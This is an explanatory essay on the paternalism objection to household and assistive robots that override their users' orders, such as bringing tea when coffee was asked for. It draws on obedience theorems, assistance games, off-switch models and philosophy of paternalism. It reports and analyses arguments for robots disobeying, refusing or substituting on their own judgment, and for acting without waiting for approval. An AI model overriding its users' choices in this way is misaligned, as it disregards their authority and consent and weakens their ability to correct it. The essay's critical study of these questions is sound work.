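# Paternalism objections to robots that override human commands for the human's benefit

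## What is the case for a robot that disobeys, and what is the objection?

Late in the afternoon, a person tells a household robot to bring coffee. From several weeks of the person's orders, the robot has inferred that they probably care more about sleeping well than about the taste of coffee. It estimates that they would be better off with tea, so it brings tea. Some AI researchers argue that assistive robots should sometimes disobey in this way, because people give mistaken orders and a robot that follows every order will carry out the mistaken ones too. The paternalism objection is that the drink was the person's to choose, and that overruling the choice for their own good wrongs them even when tea really is better for them.

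An order is whatever the person tells the robot to do at a given step, and an override is any departure from that order by the robot. (Some roboticists use "override" to mean a human countermanding a machine.) The dispute is about orders that concern the person's own affairs. Orders that would harm someone else and the larger problem of keeping powerful AI systems under human control raise different questions.

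### The case for the tea

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) make the case for disobedience with a theorem. They claim that when people do not always order what they would most prefer, a robot that infers and acts on their underlying preferences can always do better for them than one that carries out their literal orders. The obedient robot can do no better than the person's own choices, while a robot that has learned what the person wants can follow the good orders and ignore the bad ones.

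Their illustration is a self-driving car, which should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in the snow but should not let a child switch on manual driving by accident. Hardly anyone would dispute that the car should override the child. But this gives less support than it might seem to for a robot that brings tea to someone who asked for coffee. The child pressed the button by accident, is too young to drive, and would endanger other people on the road, none of which is true of an adult who deliberately asks for coffee.

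Something similar holds for the older software that Milli and colleagues cite as precedent. "Do What I Mean" programs, which date from 1970, guessed what a programmer had intended and corrected the code to match. Another system smoothed the jitter that network lag caused in a remote pointer by displaying the path it predicted the user wanted. Both corrected a mismatch between what someone was trying to do and what came out. The coffee drinker, by contrast, asked for what they wanted, and the robot objects to their wanting it.

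Milli and colleagues are more cautious than their theorem might suggest. They note that a coffee-making robot that ignores coffee orders is unlikely to sell, and they conclude that robots should err on the side of obedience for now, because any model of human preferences will almost certainly be wrong somewhere. Their long-term aim is still a robot that decides intelligently when to obey, and the objection is to that aim.

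### Reward, inference and the assistance game

The claim assumes that the robot's job is to choose whichever action it expects to earn the most reward, where reward is a number that scores what happens. Writing the right reward by hand is hard. In one textbook example, a vacuum robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt does best by dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again.

An alternative is to infer the reward that explains a person's behaviour, which is called inverse reinforcement learning. A robot that sees someone go to the coffee pot every morning can infer that they value coffee highly at that hour. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a robot that adopted the inferred reward as its own would want coffee for itself. It should instead learn that the person wants coffee, and keep serving the person.

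Their proposal is a version of what researchers now call an assistance game, in which a person and a robot act in the same setting and share one reward, which the person knows and the robot must infer. The robot earns reward only when the person does, so it has an incentive to watch, ask questions and learn from corrections. The person also has an incentive to teach. For example, someone making coffee in front of the robot would do better to explain the steps and show it where the spare coffee is than to make the coffee as efficiently as possible.

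In such a game, an order is evidence of what the person wants. If someone asks for coffee, the request raises the odds that they would most like coffee, and the robot combines it with the rest of the record. If the record points strongly enough to tea, the correct move is to bring tea. The bare model gives the order no further force, and it doesn't count the override as a loss to the person unless the designer lets the reward depend on who made the choice.

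For years researchers could solve only toy versions of these games, with around ten possible goals or fewer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant that helps people build houses in Minecraft, where there are more than 10^400 possible goals. Players needed significantly fewer actions with its help, and it was rated nearly as helpful as an expert human assistant. In one episode the assistant built the walls too tall, and after the player broke a single block, it removed the other extra blocks. The inference is impressive, but it barely tests the question of paternalism, because the player has a particular house in mind and the assistant never contests it.

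*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets a person's preferences change from round to round, but only along a sequence fixed before play begins. It doesn't cover people whose wishes change in response to what the robot does, as may well happen when a robot keeps overruling someone.

The word "autonomy" can refer to the robot's or the person's. Milli and colleagues mean the robot's when they call the extra reward from its own choices the "autonomy advantage". Formosa (2021), in *Robot Autonomy vs. Human Autonomy*, separates the two senses. A machine is autonomous to the extent that it can operate without real-time human input. A person's autonomy is their self-government, which other people ought to respect and which paternalism disrespects by bypassing their consent. Here, "autonomy" on its own means the person's.

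### Refusing, substituting, preventing

A robot can disobey the coffee order by refusing to bring anything, by substituting tea, or by preventing the person from making coffee themselves, for example by locking the cupboard. The charge of paternalism applies differently to each.

Preventing is the plainest case. Groll (2018), in *Paternalism and Rights*, imagines Fatima, whose doctors have warned her that loud concerts without earplugs may cost her her hearing. Her friend Rob hides her car keys so that she cannot drive to one. Kühler (2021), in *Exploring the phenomenon and ethical issues of AI paternalism in health apps*, gives a machine counterpart, a car that recognises a drunk or exhausted driver and will not start. (A drunk driver endangers others as well, so the driver's own good is only part of the reason for that one.)

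Refusing can seem paternalistic, though it looks milder because it seems to leave the person where they would have been without a robot. Groll changes the story so that Fatima can reach the concert only in Rob's car, and Rob hides his own keys. Many people would still call this paternalistic, even though he has taken nothing of hers. Groll argues that competent adults have a right to be the only ones who act solely, or overridingly, for the sake of their own good. Others need authorisation to help, and Rob lacks it whether he hides Fatima's keys or his own.

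A household robot is in a weaker position than Rob, because it often belongs to the person giving the order and has no keys of its own to withhold. Ownership seems to affect people's judgements. Robohub's *Should a care robot bring an alcoholic a drink?* (2015) describes a poll about Emma, a 68-year-old alcoholic in poor health who orders her care robot to fetch a drink against her doctor's advice. More than three quarters of the 325 responses favoured compliance at least some of the time if Emma owns the robot, compared with fewer than half if somebody else owns it. But respondents split evenly when asked whether ownership should matter, so people may not endorse this intuition on reflection. The pollsters also do not claim that the results represent the public.

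Emma's case also shows that the more someone relies on a robot, the less its refusing to help differs from preventing them from acting. She cannot fetch the bottle herself, so the robot's refusal keeps it from her. *The Problem of Ableist Paternalism in Assistive Robotics* (Ghosh, Liedo and Riek, 2024) raises the same worry about robotic wheelchairs, whose users depend on the machine to move around.

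It also matters whether the refusal is final. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, discuss a robot that will not bring a beer to an alcoholic, and argue that the user should be able to overrule a refusal based on the user's own safety. A refusal that the person can overrule is close to advice. Mirsky's *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) argues that a machine's refusal is real disobedience from the user's point of view, even if the machine is only doing what its makers built it to do.

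Substitution is harder to classify. The person who receives tea can send it back and walk to the kitchen, so they still have their options. But their decision no longer determines what the robot does. *Paternalism and our Rational Powers* (Cholbi, 2016) treats this as central to the wrong of paternalism. On that view, the paternalist inserts their own judgment between what a person decides and what happens, so refusals and silences can be paternalistic too. Substitution has the added danger that the person may not notice it. A robot that brings decaffeinated coffee without saying so gives them no chance to object.

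### What makes an act paternalistic

The standard definition comes from the philosopher Gerald Dworkin, who sets it out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* entry. One party acts paternalistically towards another, by doing something or by omitting to do it, when three conditions hold:

- The act or omission interferes with the other person's liberty or autonomy.
- The other person has not consented to it.
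- The one who interferes does so only because they believe it will improve the other's welfare, or otherwise promote that person's interests, values or good.

It is debatable whether the tea counts as interference, for the reasons just given. The user does not seem to have consented, unless buying the robot counts as consent. Kühler doubts that general consent to use a system covers each particular thing the system does.

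The aim of benefit is a difficult condition to apply to robots, because they do not have beliefs or intentions in the ordinary sense. Kühler loosens the condition slightly, so that goal-directed behaviour is enough if the system behaves as if it had a notion of what is good for the user. Ghosh and colleagues prefer the term "robot-mediated" paternalism, to keep attention on the people who designed the robot. The difference matters for blame but much less for design, since on either account someone chose the robot's reward. A robot in an assistance game meets the condition more clearly than most paternalistic people do, because its only reward is the person's reward. Human motives are mixed, so Dworkin's "only because" is often hard to establish for people.

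The definition leaves open whether paternalism is wrong. On the mainstream view, according to *Paternalism and Exclusion* (van Oosterum 2024), it is wrong *pro tanto*, meaning that there is always a real reason against it, but stronger reasons can outweigh that one. So proving that bringing the tea is paternalistic would not settle whether the robot should bring it.

The strength of the objection depends largely on whether the person's order was fully voluntary. Soft paternalism overrides only choices that are not fully voluntary, for instance because the person is ignorant or impaired, while hard paternalism also overrides voluntary ones. The usual example is John Stuart Mill's traveller, who is about to step onto a damaged bridge and does not understand the language of the people trying to warn him. A soft paternalist would hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows about the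 damage, and would let him go on if he does. A hard paternalist would sometimes stop him anyway. Keeping the child away from the car's controls is soft paternalism, if it is paternalism at all. Bringing tea instead of coffee could be either. It is soft if the person has lost track of the time and thinks it is still morning, and hard if they know that coffee will keep them awake and want it regardless. A robot that has only a record of past orders may be unable to tell which.

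According to *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023), a typical case of unjustified paternalism is a product designed to help a person by someone who doesn't understand that person's goals and values. The robot with the tea has at least tried to learn them, which counts in its favor. In *Internal and External Paternalism*, Ben-Moshe argues that correcting people by their own deeper values is easier to justify than imposing someone else's, but still classes such correction as paternalism.

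### The charges, and a choice for the designer

The objection comes to three charges.

- The robot ignores the person's authority, because it treats as a clue an order that the person gave in order to settle the matter.
- The robot lacks the person's consent, because they never agreed to let it replace what they asked for.
- The robot denies the person's right to err, because running one's own life includes making some choices that turn out badly.

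A robot can face some of the three charges without facing the others. Someone who tells the robot at breakfast to refuse them coffee after four has consented to the refusal, which leaves open whether they have the authority to change their mind at five. More accurate inference doesn't answer any of the charges, since a robot could be right about the tea every afternoon and still face all three.

Defenders of the robot can reply that if people care about deciding for themselves, a robot that fully understood their preferences would consider that one along with the others. The designer then has to choose whether to include respect for the person's autonomy in the reward, as something the robot weighs, or to impose it as a rule that the robot has no discretion to override.

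The simplest reward term is an override penalty, an amount that the designer subtracts from the robot's reward each time it departs from an order. The robot then brings the coffee unless the tea is better by more than the penalty. How well the penalty suits the problem depends partly on what welfare is. *The Veto Variable* (2026) contrasts hedonic accounts, on which welfare is a matter of pleasure, with accounts that count autonomy and informed consent as parts of welfare. If only pleasure counts, an override that leaves the person more comfortable does them no harm, and the penalty has no basis in their welfare. But every override that infringes autonomy does some harm if autonomy is part of welfare, and a reward that omits this harm misrepresents what is good for the person.

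A constraint of obedience, by contrast, removes disobedient actions from the robot's options, so no gain, however large, can lead it to override a command. That seems closer to what would answer the charge about authority, since a person who insists that the decision is theirs isn't asking the robot to require a larger benefit before overriding them. But a constraint with no exceptions would also require the car to obey the child.

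## How does disobeying an order come to count as a gain?

In the simple model behind the theorem, the person orders the robot to do something at each step, and the robot updates its estimate of what the person wants. It then takes whichever action scores best on that estimate, whether or not the person ordered it. The model includes no way for the person to explain an order or for the robot to ask about one.

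### Orders, inference and action

Milli and colleagues score actions with a weighted sum. Every action has features, which are measurable aspects to which a person might attach value. For a drink, these could be its warmth and its caffeine. The person gives each feature a weight, which can be negative, and the reward is the sum of the features multiplied by their weights:

R(s, a) = θ · φ(s, a)

Here s is the situation, a is the robot's action, φ(s, a) lists the features of that action, and θ lists the person's weights. As in any assistance game, only the person knows θ at the start.

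The order appears nowhere in this formula, which is why an override carries no cost of its own unless the designer adds a penalty.

To use an order as evidence about θ, the robot needs a model of how people choose orders. Milli and colleagues assume that the person is noisily rational, meaning that they usually give the best order but err at random, less often when the error would be worse. The probability of an order o is proportional to exp(R(s, o)/β), where β measures how error-prone the person is. The person nearly always gives the best order when β is close to zero, and their orders become closer to random as β increases.

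For most of their results, Milli and colleagues also assume that what the robot does now doesn't affect the situations it will face later, so the robot never has a reason to try something just to see what happens.

They then define obedience, O, as the probability that the robot does what the person ordered, and the autonomy advantage, Δ, as the expected extra reward from the robot's own choice over the ordered one. When the robot obeys, its choice is the ordered action, so the extra reward is zero. Any gain must therefore come from overrides, which means Δ can be above zero only if O is below one.

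### The coffee order in numbers

An example with invented numbers shows how an override can count as a gain. Suppose the person's preferred drink is worth 2 to them and the other drink is worth 0, β = 2, and the robot is already 90% sure that the person prefers tea. Under the formula for a noisily rational person, an order then matches the person's preference with probability e/(e + 1), or about 73%.

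The person says "coffee". Either they prefer coffee and ordered correctly, which has probability 0.10 × 0.73 = 0.073, or they prefer tea and ordered the wrong drink, which has probability 0.90 × 0.27 = 0.242. The chance that they prefer coffee is therefore 0.073/(0.073 + 0.242), or 23%. This is more than double the robot's earlier estimate of 10%, but tea still has the higher expected reward, at 1.54 against 0.46 for coffee. The robot therefore brings tea, for an expected gain of 1.07 over obeying.

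If the person had said "tea", the robot would also have brought tea. They say "tea" about 68% of the time, so O is 0.68, and Δ is the remaining 32% multiplied by 1.07, or 0.34. Calling this robot 68% obedient in the ordinary sense would be misleading, because O measures how often the robot's action agrees with the order, and the order makes no difference to what this robot does.

The chance that the person prefers coffee rises to 45% after a second consecutive order for coffee and to 69% after a third, when the robot finally obeys. But the model treats the three orders as independent pieces of evidence, each with the same chance of error. It cannot represent someone who repeats an order because the robot just ignored it.

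This result depends heavily on the assumed error rate, and it is hard to imagine an adult who asks for the wrong drink more than a quarter of the time. With only two drinks and equal stakes, the robot obeys exactly when it considers the person's order more reliable than its own prior estimate, so it would bring the coffee if it thought the person ordered correctly more than 90% of the time. The robot also needs little evidence to become about 90% sure that the person prefers tea. Starting from even odds, a record with two more orders for tea than for coffee would make it 88% sure.

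A maximum-likelihood robot, by contrast, would obey the first order, because it ignores its prior estimate and picks the weights that make the observed orders most probable. An order for coffee has a probability of 73% if the person prefers coffee and 27% if they prefer tea, so this robot concludes that they prefer coffee and brings it.

### The theorems

The robot that brings tea is the optimal robot of Theorem 1. It acts on the posterior mean, which is the average of all the weights the person might have, each counted in proportion to its probability given the orders so far. Milli and colleagues prove that this robot's Δ is never negative at any step. The proof is that obeying is always one of the robot's options and the robot picks the option with the highest expected reward, so it can't expect to do worse than by obeying. This result is close to true by definition. It becomes a substantive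 claim about people's lives when we assume that the robot's expectations are correct.

Theorem 2 covers the long-run behavior of any robot whose estimate settles on the person's true weights. The robot eventually does what the person would order if they never made mistakes. Its Δ rises to the largest value possible, and its obedience falls to the fraction of orders that are best. In outline, the proof is that the robot acts perfectly once its estimate is right, and the chance that the estimate is still wrong shrinks to zero. The robot therefore eventually helps people more if they make more mistakes.

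Theorem 3 shows that the optimal robot always obeys if and only if the person never errs. If every order is the best one, the robot can discard any weights that would make the latest order a mistake, and obeying is best on all the weights that remain. Conversely, a robot that always obeys has a Δ of zero forever. Since Δ approaches its largest possible value, that value must also be zero, so the person makes no mistakes.

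Theorem 4 is about the first order, given before the robot has learned much. The maximum-likelihood robot obeys this order if any weights would make it the best one. (Strictly, the designer has to cap the size of the weights, since larger weights would otherwise always fit a single order better.) If any other robot of this kind would obey the first order, the maximum-likelihood robot would too. The optimal robot may disobey such an order, as the coffee case shows.

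Some orders fail even this generous test. A robot might score coffee by size alone. A large is then best for anyone who puts a positive weight on size, and a small for anyone who puts a negative weight on it, so no weight makes a medium the best choice. A person who orders a medium will not get one, even if they are rational, because the robot's description of coffee is too crude.

Theorem 5 shows that a maximum-likelihood robot with the wrong β behaves exactly as it would with the right one, because the error multiplies all the estimated weights by the same number and leaves the ranking of actions unchanged. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same rescaling fact. A wrong β can change what the optimal robot does, because β determines how much an order counts against what the robot already believed. In the coffee case, the optimal robot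 would obey the first order if its β were below about 0.9 and override it if β were higher. A designer who thinks people are less competent will therefore build a robot that overrules them more, even if those people are as competent as anyone else.

### An advantage on average

Theorem 1 does not imply that each override helps. In the coffee case, 23% of the people who say "coffee" do prefer it, and the robot brings them tea anyway. The gain is an average over everyone the person might turn out to be, and the robot can achieve it by doing badly by some of them:

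| The person prefers | Robot's starting estimate | Reward if the robot obeys | Reward if the robot infers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | 90% | 1.46 | 2.00 |
| Coffee | 10% | 1.46 | 0.00 |
| Average | | 1.46 | 1.80 |

On the first order, tea drinkers gain 0.54 each and coffee drinkers lose 1.46. The average is a gain because tea drinkers are nine times as common. The policy is optimal given the information the robot had, but that is not much consolation to someone who prefers coffee. The robot learns, so the losses eventually stop, but that person will place between six and seven orders, on average, before the robot first brings coffee.

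The result also depends on several assumptions about the person and the robot. They share one reward, so the robot has no other interest, such as its manufacturer's. The robot's model is correct, meaning it has the right features, a sensible prior and the right account of how people err. The person also has a true preference, a fixed θ, and each order either follows from it or departs from it by mistake (whether people always have such a preference is a further question). In this model, someone who orders coffee fully aware that it will keep them awake is either revealing that they prefer coffee or making an error.

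*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier attempts to model uncertain or error-prone people all assumed that the way a person chooses stays fixed over time. The paper instead tries to infer preferences from someone who is still learning.

### When the robot's model is wrong

Milli and colleagues expect a robot's model of a person to be wrong somewhere, so they also examine what happens when it is. They simulated a maximum-likelihood robot with 10 actions, 10 features and β = 2, drawing the person's weights and each action's features at random. With the right model, the robot did better than an obedient one, and its advantage grew towards the maximum. It obeyed less as it learned, until it followed only the best orders. When the simulated person made more mistakes, the robot's eventual advantage was larger but took longer to develop, because mistaken orders are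 also poor evidence of what the person wants.

When the robot's model lacked features that the person cared about, the robot obeyed less than it should have. Δ could then turn negative, meaning that the person would have been better off with an obedient robot. Milli and colleagues write that "the autonomy advantage can easily become the rebellion regret." For example, suppose that someone orders coffee on evenings when a friend is coming over, but the robot's model doesn't include whether company is coming. The robot will treat those orders as noise and bring tea on the evenings when the person most wants coffee.

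Extra features did much less harm. A robot that tracked irrelevant features was more obedient than one with the right model, because it had more ways to make sense of an odd order, but it still eventually reached the maximum advantage. So a designer who is unsure whether a feature matters to people should include it.

Carey's reply, *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), uses a small game to show that the gain depends on the robot having a correct model. The robot has a one-in-ten chance of containing a sign error, which can lead it to treat an outcome worth −50 as a large gain and pursue it whatever the person orders. This happens 5% of the time and lowers the average reward by 2.5. The person can never win more than 2, so no way of giving orders makes the robot worth having. If the designer adds an order to shut down and hard-wires the robot to follow it, the person can get an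 average of 0.9. The game is contrived, but the problem is general, because a robot with wrong beliefs may expect gains that aren't real.

Milli and colleagues propose a trial period to detect missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders regardless of its own estimates. For each one, it also calculates whether a maximum-likelihood robot would have obeyed if that had been the only order it had ever received. By Theorem 4, the answer should nearly always be yes if the robot has the right features. If the answer is often no, the robot treats its features as inadequate and keeps obeying indefinitely. Otherwise, it starts acting on its own estimates. In the simulations, this robot did better than the plain maximum-likelihood robot when features were missing, and equally well when none were.

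The test only detects orders that the robot can't explain at all, though, so it is weaker than it sounds. In a choice between coffee and tea it would detect nothing, since a liking for coffee explains any order for coffee. Even with ten actions, a robot that has nine of the ten features can find weights that make any one of the actions the best, at least when the features are random, as in the simulations, so it would pass the trial with a feature missing. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) reports a similar limitation in a related method, where a robot with the wrong set of features can still explain what people do fairly well and wrongly attribute the rest to slight noise in their behaviour. Carey objects more generally that a safeguard against some errors in the model leaves the robot unresponsive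 to correction when the model has others.

A robot could also ask about a person's preferences. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, consider someone who shows a robot how to carry a cup of coffee across a table and passes a laptop at varying distances. The robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or was just concentrating on keeping the cup upright. Their method picks out features that vary a lot between demonstrations, tells the person which ones the robot is unsure about, and requests new demonstrations with those in mind. In simulation and in a study with a real robot arm, this recovered people's preferences better than random questions or more demonstrations without guidance. But the robot can only ask about features that someone has already put on a list of candidates.

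The model can also be wrong about the kind of errors people make. Theorem 5 covers a robot that misjudges how much people err, but it doesn't cover this case. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared robots that had the correct model of a person's irrationality with robots that assumed random noise, and found that the wrong assumption did far more damage than the irrationality itself. For example, a short-sighted person may settle for a nearby reward because they don't look far enough ahead to notice a better one. A robot that assumes random noise would conclude that the nearby reward must be about as good.

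The mistake most likely to justify bringing the coffee drinker tea is a systematic one, such as ordering coffee every afternoon without ever thinking ahead to bedtime. A robot that expects random errors will treat those orders as strong and consistent evidence that the person prefers coffee, so it will obey unless something else the person does reveals the mistake. The robot is therefore better at correcting slips, which people would mostly be happy to have corrected, than at correcting bad habits.

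For reward inference in general, *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) identifies mild assumptions under which the error in the inferred reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of the person. Under these assumptions, a nearly correct model gives nearly correct preferences. This is reassuring for a designer whose model is close to the truth, but it doesn't help one who can't tell how close it is.

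For these reasons, Milli and colleagues advise erring towards obedience for now. They recommend the maximum-likelihood robot over the supposedly optimal one, a model with too many features over one with too few, and a period of plain obedience at the start. A designer can also phase obedience out without losing any of the long-run advantage, by having the robot obey automatically with a probability that falls towards zero. These measures make the robot slower to act on its own judgment, but they don't give the order any authority. A robot that turned out to have an excellent model would still be free to stop obeying.

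### The off switch

The same trade-off appears in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a closely related model. A robot doesn't know whether its action would be good or bad for a person. It can act straight away, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to approve it or switch the robot off. If the person is rational, waiting is never worse than the other options, because the person will approve the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

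The argument weakens when the person makes mistakes. Suppose the robot proposes to replace the person's coffee with tea. The swap is worth +2 if they prefer tea and −2 if they prefer coffee, and the robot is 90% sure they prefer tea. Acting at once has an expected value of 1.6. Waiting for a rational person's approval is worth 1.8, so the robot should wait. But if the person is noisily rational with β = 2, they will reject 27% of good swaps and approve 27% of bad ones. Waiting is then worth only 1.26, so the robot should go ahead without asking.

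Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this consequence, and for some people it is clearly right. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give its passenger an off switch. They also show that if a designer makes a robot less certain than its evidence warrants, the robot defers more but is less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose from.

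A person who reasons perfectly can still lack information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes a user who wants to delete some files and an assistant that has code for doing it. The user knows which version of the operating system is installed, and only the assistant knows which version the code suits. If the assistant always waits for approval, the pair's average payoff is at most 1. If it runs the older, safer kind of code immediately and asks only about the newer kind, which could crash the computer, the average rises to 1.75. So the best assistant sometimes acts without permission, even though the user is perfectly rational.

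Garber and colleagues prove, however, that an assistant in this setting loses nothing by leaving the decision to the user if it can tell them everything it has observed. The robot with the tea would explain what it has noticed about the person's sleep and then bring whatever they ask for. The proof assumes that the person will use the information rationally, which the robot in the 2017 model doubts. Partial communication is less dependable and can even lead the best assistant to defer less.

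### Larger games, corrections and questions

Recent work has made assistance games more practical but has also cast doubt on some of the 2017 assumptions. Laidlaw and colleagues built their Minecraft assistant by training a neural network to predict the player's goal and next moves, then using those predictions to plan. People rated the assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human and 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate one.

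The assistant needed a model of its human partner, and Laidlaw and colleagues tried one that was approximately noisily rational. This model built houses much faster than real players did and predicted their moves far less accurately than models trained on recordings of people playing. The best assistants came from a model that combined imitation of real players with some planning. This evidence comes from one game, but it suggests that a robot relying on the 2017 account of human error would often be wrong about when someone had made a mistake.

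Optimal behavior for the robot may also be well defined but infeasible to compute. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* gives efficient methods by which a person and an assistant can learn to obtain about 63% of the reward of the best joint strategy, and proves that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held assumption in complexity theory is false.

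A more pressing question for paternalism is whether the person can correct a robot that is wrong about what they want. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, found that the person sometimes cannot, even in a very simple building task. Two blocks are in place. The person wants two more at the side, but the robot suspects that they want one at the side and one on top. If the person puts a block at the side, that fits both designs, and the robot puts the last one on top. If they put a block on top, the robot puts the last one at the side. When the robot starts out more than two-thirds sure of the wrong design, the person cannot stop it from building that design, however rational the robot takes them to be.

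Their remedy is for the robot to treat what the person does as a deliberate signal. A person who wanted a block on top could have put one there, so if they put it at the side, the robot can infer that they want both at the side. A single move is then enough to correct the robot, whatever it believed beforehand. The proof applies to games in which each goal has its own signal and the person loses nothing by sending it, and it assumes the person is close to perfectly rational.

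That is an improvement when an order is ambiguous, but "coffee" was not ambiguous. The robot brings tea because it doubts that the person ordered what they would most like, and reading the order as a deliberate message doesn't remove that doubt.

Asking the user a question can help, but it isn't always the best choice. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes a language-model assistant that asks when the expected improvement in the result outweighs the bother of answering. In household planning tasks with simulated users, it satisfied 56–59% of their preferences, compared with 44% for an assistant trained to ask clarifying questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. When users could easily correct the assistant afterwards, acting first and accepting the correction often worked better than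 asking.

By the same reasoning, the robot that has just heard "coffee" should check with the person if it expects a reliable answer. Knowing for certain which drink they prefer would raise the expected reward from 1.54 to 2, so the robot should ask if doing so lowers the person's reward by less than 0.46. But if the robot thinks the answer is as likely to be mistaken as the order was, asking would not raise the expected reward. Hearing "coffee" again would raise the chance that they prefer coffee to only 45%, so the robot would bring tea whatever they said.

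## Is it paternalism if the robot is only correcting a mistake?

A defender of the robot can reply that it is only correcting a mistake. The robot brings tea because it estimates that the person would like tea most, so it serves their aims better than the order did. It has no aims of its own, and it isn't enforcing a doctor's or a manufacturer's idea of a good life. On this view, the robot does for its owner what "Do What I Mean" programs did for programmers. Milli and colleagues also compare it to assistive teleoperation, which hardly anyone would call paternalism. In assistive teleoperation, someone steers a robot remotely, and because their control movements are noisy, the robot acts on its best guess at what they are trying to do.

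Whether this defence works depends on the kind of mistake the person made. It also assumes that each order more or less accurately expresses a preference the person already has. Computer scientists and economists have both found problems with that assumption.

### Five ways to order the wrong drink

A robot that swaps coffee for tea usually meets two of the three conditions for paternalism in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. It acts for the person's good, and it does so without their consent unless they agreed to swaps beforehand. Whether a correction is paternalistic therefore depends on the third condition, interference with the person's liberty or autonomy, which varies with the mistake.

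Dworkin's entry also separates weak from strong paternalism. A weak paternalist interferes only with the means people choose, and only when those means are likely to defeat their ends. A strong paternalist will also interfere with ends that seem mistaken. If someone really prefers safety to convenience, a weak paternalist would make them wear a seatbelt. Only a strong paternalist would force a helmet on a motorcyclist who cares more about the wind in their hair than about the extra safety.

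This distinction differs from the one between soft and hard paternalism, which concerns whether the choice was voluntary. The two are easy to confuse, and *Counting the Dragon's Teeth and Claws* (Pope, 2004) gives "weak" as another name for "soft". The five cases below show that the difference matters for the robot.

| What went wrong | Example | If the robot brings tea |
|---|---|---|
| A slip | They mean to say "tea" and say "coffee" | Not paternalism |
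| A false belief | They think the coffee is decaffeinated | Weak and soft |
| A poor choice of means | They want to do well in tomorrow's exam and order coffee to revise late; the robot has told them that sleep would help more, and they disagree | Weak but hard |
| Weakness of will | They judge that tea would be better, and order coffee anyway | Weak but usually hard |
| An unusual aim | They care more about good coffee than about sleep | Strong and hard |

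The software analogy fits the slip, because the person decided on tea and a robot that brings tea carries out that decision. In the other four cases they decided on coffee, so bringing tea interferes with their decision. If they falsely believe the coffee is decaffeinated, the interference is soft paternalism, which Pope calls morally uncontroversial. A guide dog does something similar when it refuses to step in front of a car that its handler can't see.

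The defence starts to fail in the exam case. The student has heard the advice, is thinking clearly, and disagrees about what will help. Even if the robot is right about sleep and shares the student's aim, stopping the student is hard paternalism. Serving someone's own aims makes a robot's paternalism weak, but the robot could still be overriding a fully voluntary choice, which is what most opponents of paternalism object to.

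Weakness of will, or akrasia, is the hard case in which an override is easiest to defend, because it follows the person's own judgment. But someone who orders coffee against their better judgment usually knows what they are doing, and the choice is voluntary unless the craving amounts to a compulsion.

A person who acts on an unusual aim may be making no mistake by their own standards. Dworkin compares a man who jumps out of a window because he thinks he will float to the ground with one who jumps because he believes it is important to be spontaneous. A weak paternalist may restrain the first man but not the second. The robot in the 2017 model can easily confuse the two cases, because it represents an unusual aim only as a set of weights to which it assigns low probability. The less common a person's tastes are, the more likely the robot is to treat their orders as mistakes.

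Ben-Moshe argues for extending soft paternalism to voluntary choices that conflict with what the person most deeply values. In one example, Mr. R. is paralysed in a riding accident and a few days later asks his doctors to disconnect his ventilator. He has full decisional capacity, but two years earlier he told his wife that he would never prefer death, whatever his physical condition. An intern thinks that the request doesn't reflect who Mr. R. is and that the doctors should refuse it.

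Ben-Moshe finds this easiest to justify if Mr. R. could come to agree by thinking it through. If he has talked it over for a long time and still wants to die, his doctors should concede that this may be what he really wants. They should also keep asking themselves whether they are projecting their own values onto him.

A household robot has the kind of evidence the intern relies on, since a record of past orders is evidence of what someone has long valued. But it is much less able than the intern to tell when to concede. The robot in the coffee example gives in at the third consecutive order because its calculation then favors obeying, whether or not the person has thought about the matter in the meantime.

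### The traveller on the bridge

Soft paternalism must explain why ignorance permits interference and when that permission ends. The usual source is Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). In Mill's version of the bridge case, there is no time to warn the traveller. Mill says anyone may then hold him back without really infringing his liberty, because being free means doing as one wishes, and the traveller does not wish to fall into the river.

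Mill then limits this permission to cases where harm is certain. When harm is only possible, nobody but the traveller can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk, so other people should warn him but not stop him. Mill makes exceptions for a child, for someone who is delirious, and for someone too excited or absorbed to think properly.

For the same reason, he accepts warning labels on poisons, since a buyer "cannot wish not to know" that the bottle is poisonous. But he opposes requiring a doctor's certificate for every sale, because that would sometimes keep poisons from people with a legitimate use for them.

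The coffee order fails both of Mill's tests for using force. Coffee late in the afternoon makes a bad night's sleep more likely but not certain, and the robot has plenty of time to warn the person. Mill's argument instead supports the equivalent of a label, so the robot may point out, without being asked, that it is after five and the coffee isn't decaffeinated. Most people who had lost track of the time would be glad to hear it.

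Once the person has heard this, the robot no longer has permission to interfere. Joel Feinberg's version of soft paternalism, as Dworkin describes it, allows others to provide information or point out a flaw in someone's reasoning, but requires them to respect any voluntary choice the person then makes. So if the informed person still asks for coffee, the robot should bring it.

The 2017 model cannot represent this change. In the model, a second order is one more noisy reading of the same preference, and the robot still brings tea. A designer who wanted a soft paternalist would have to give the robot some record of what the person knew when they gave the order, and give an informed order much more weight than an uninformed one.

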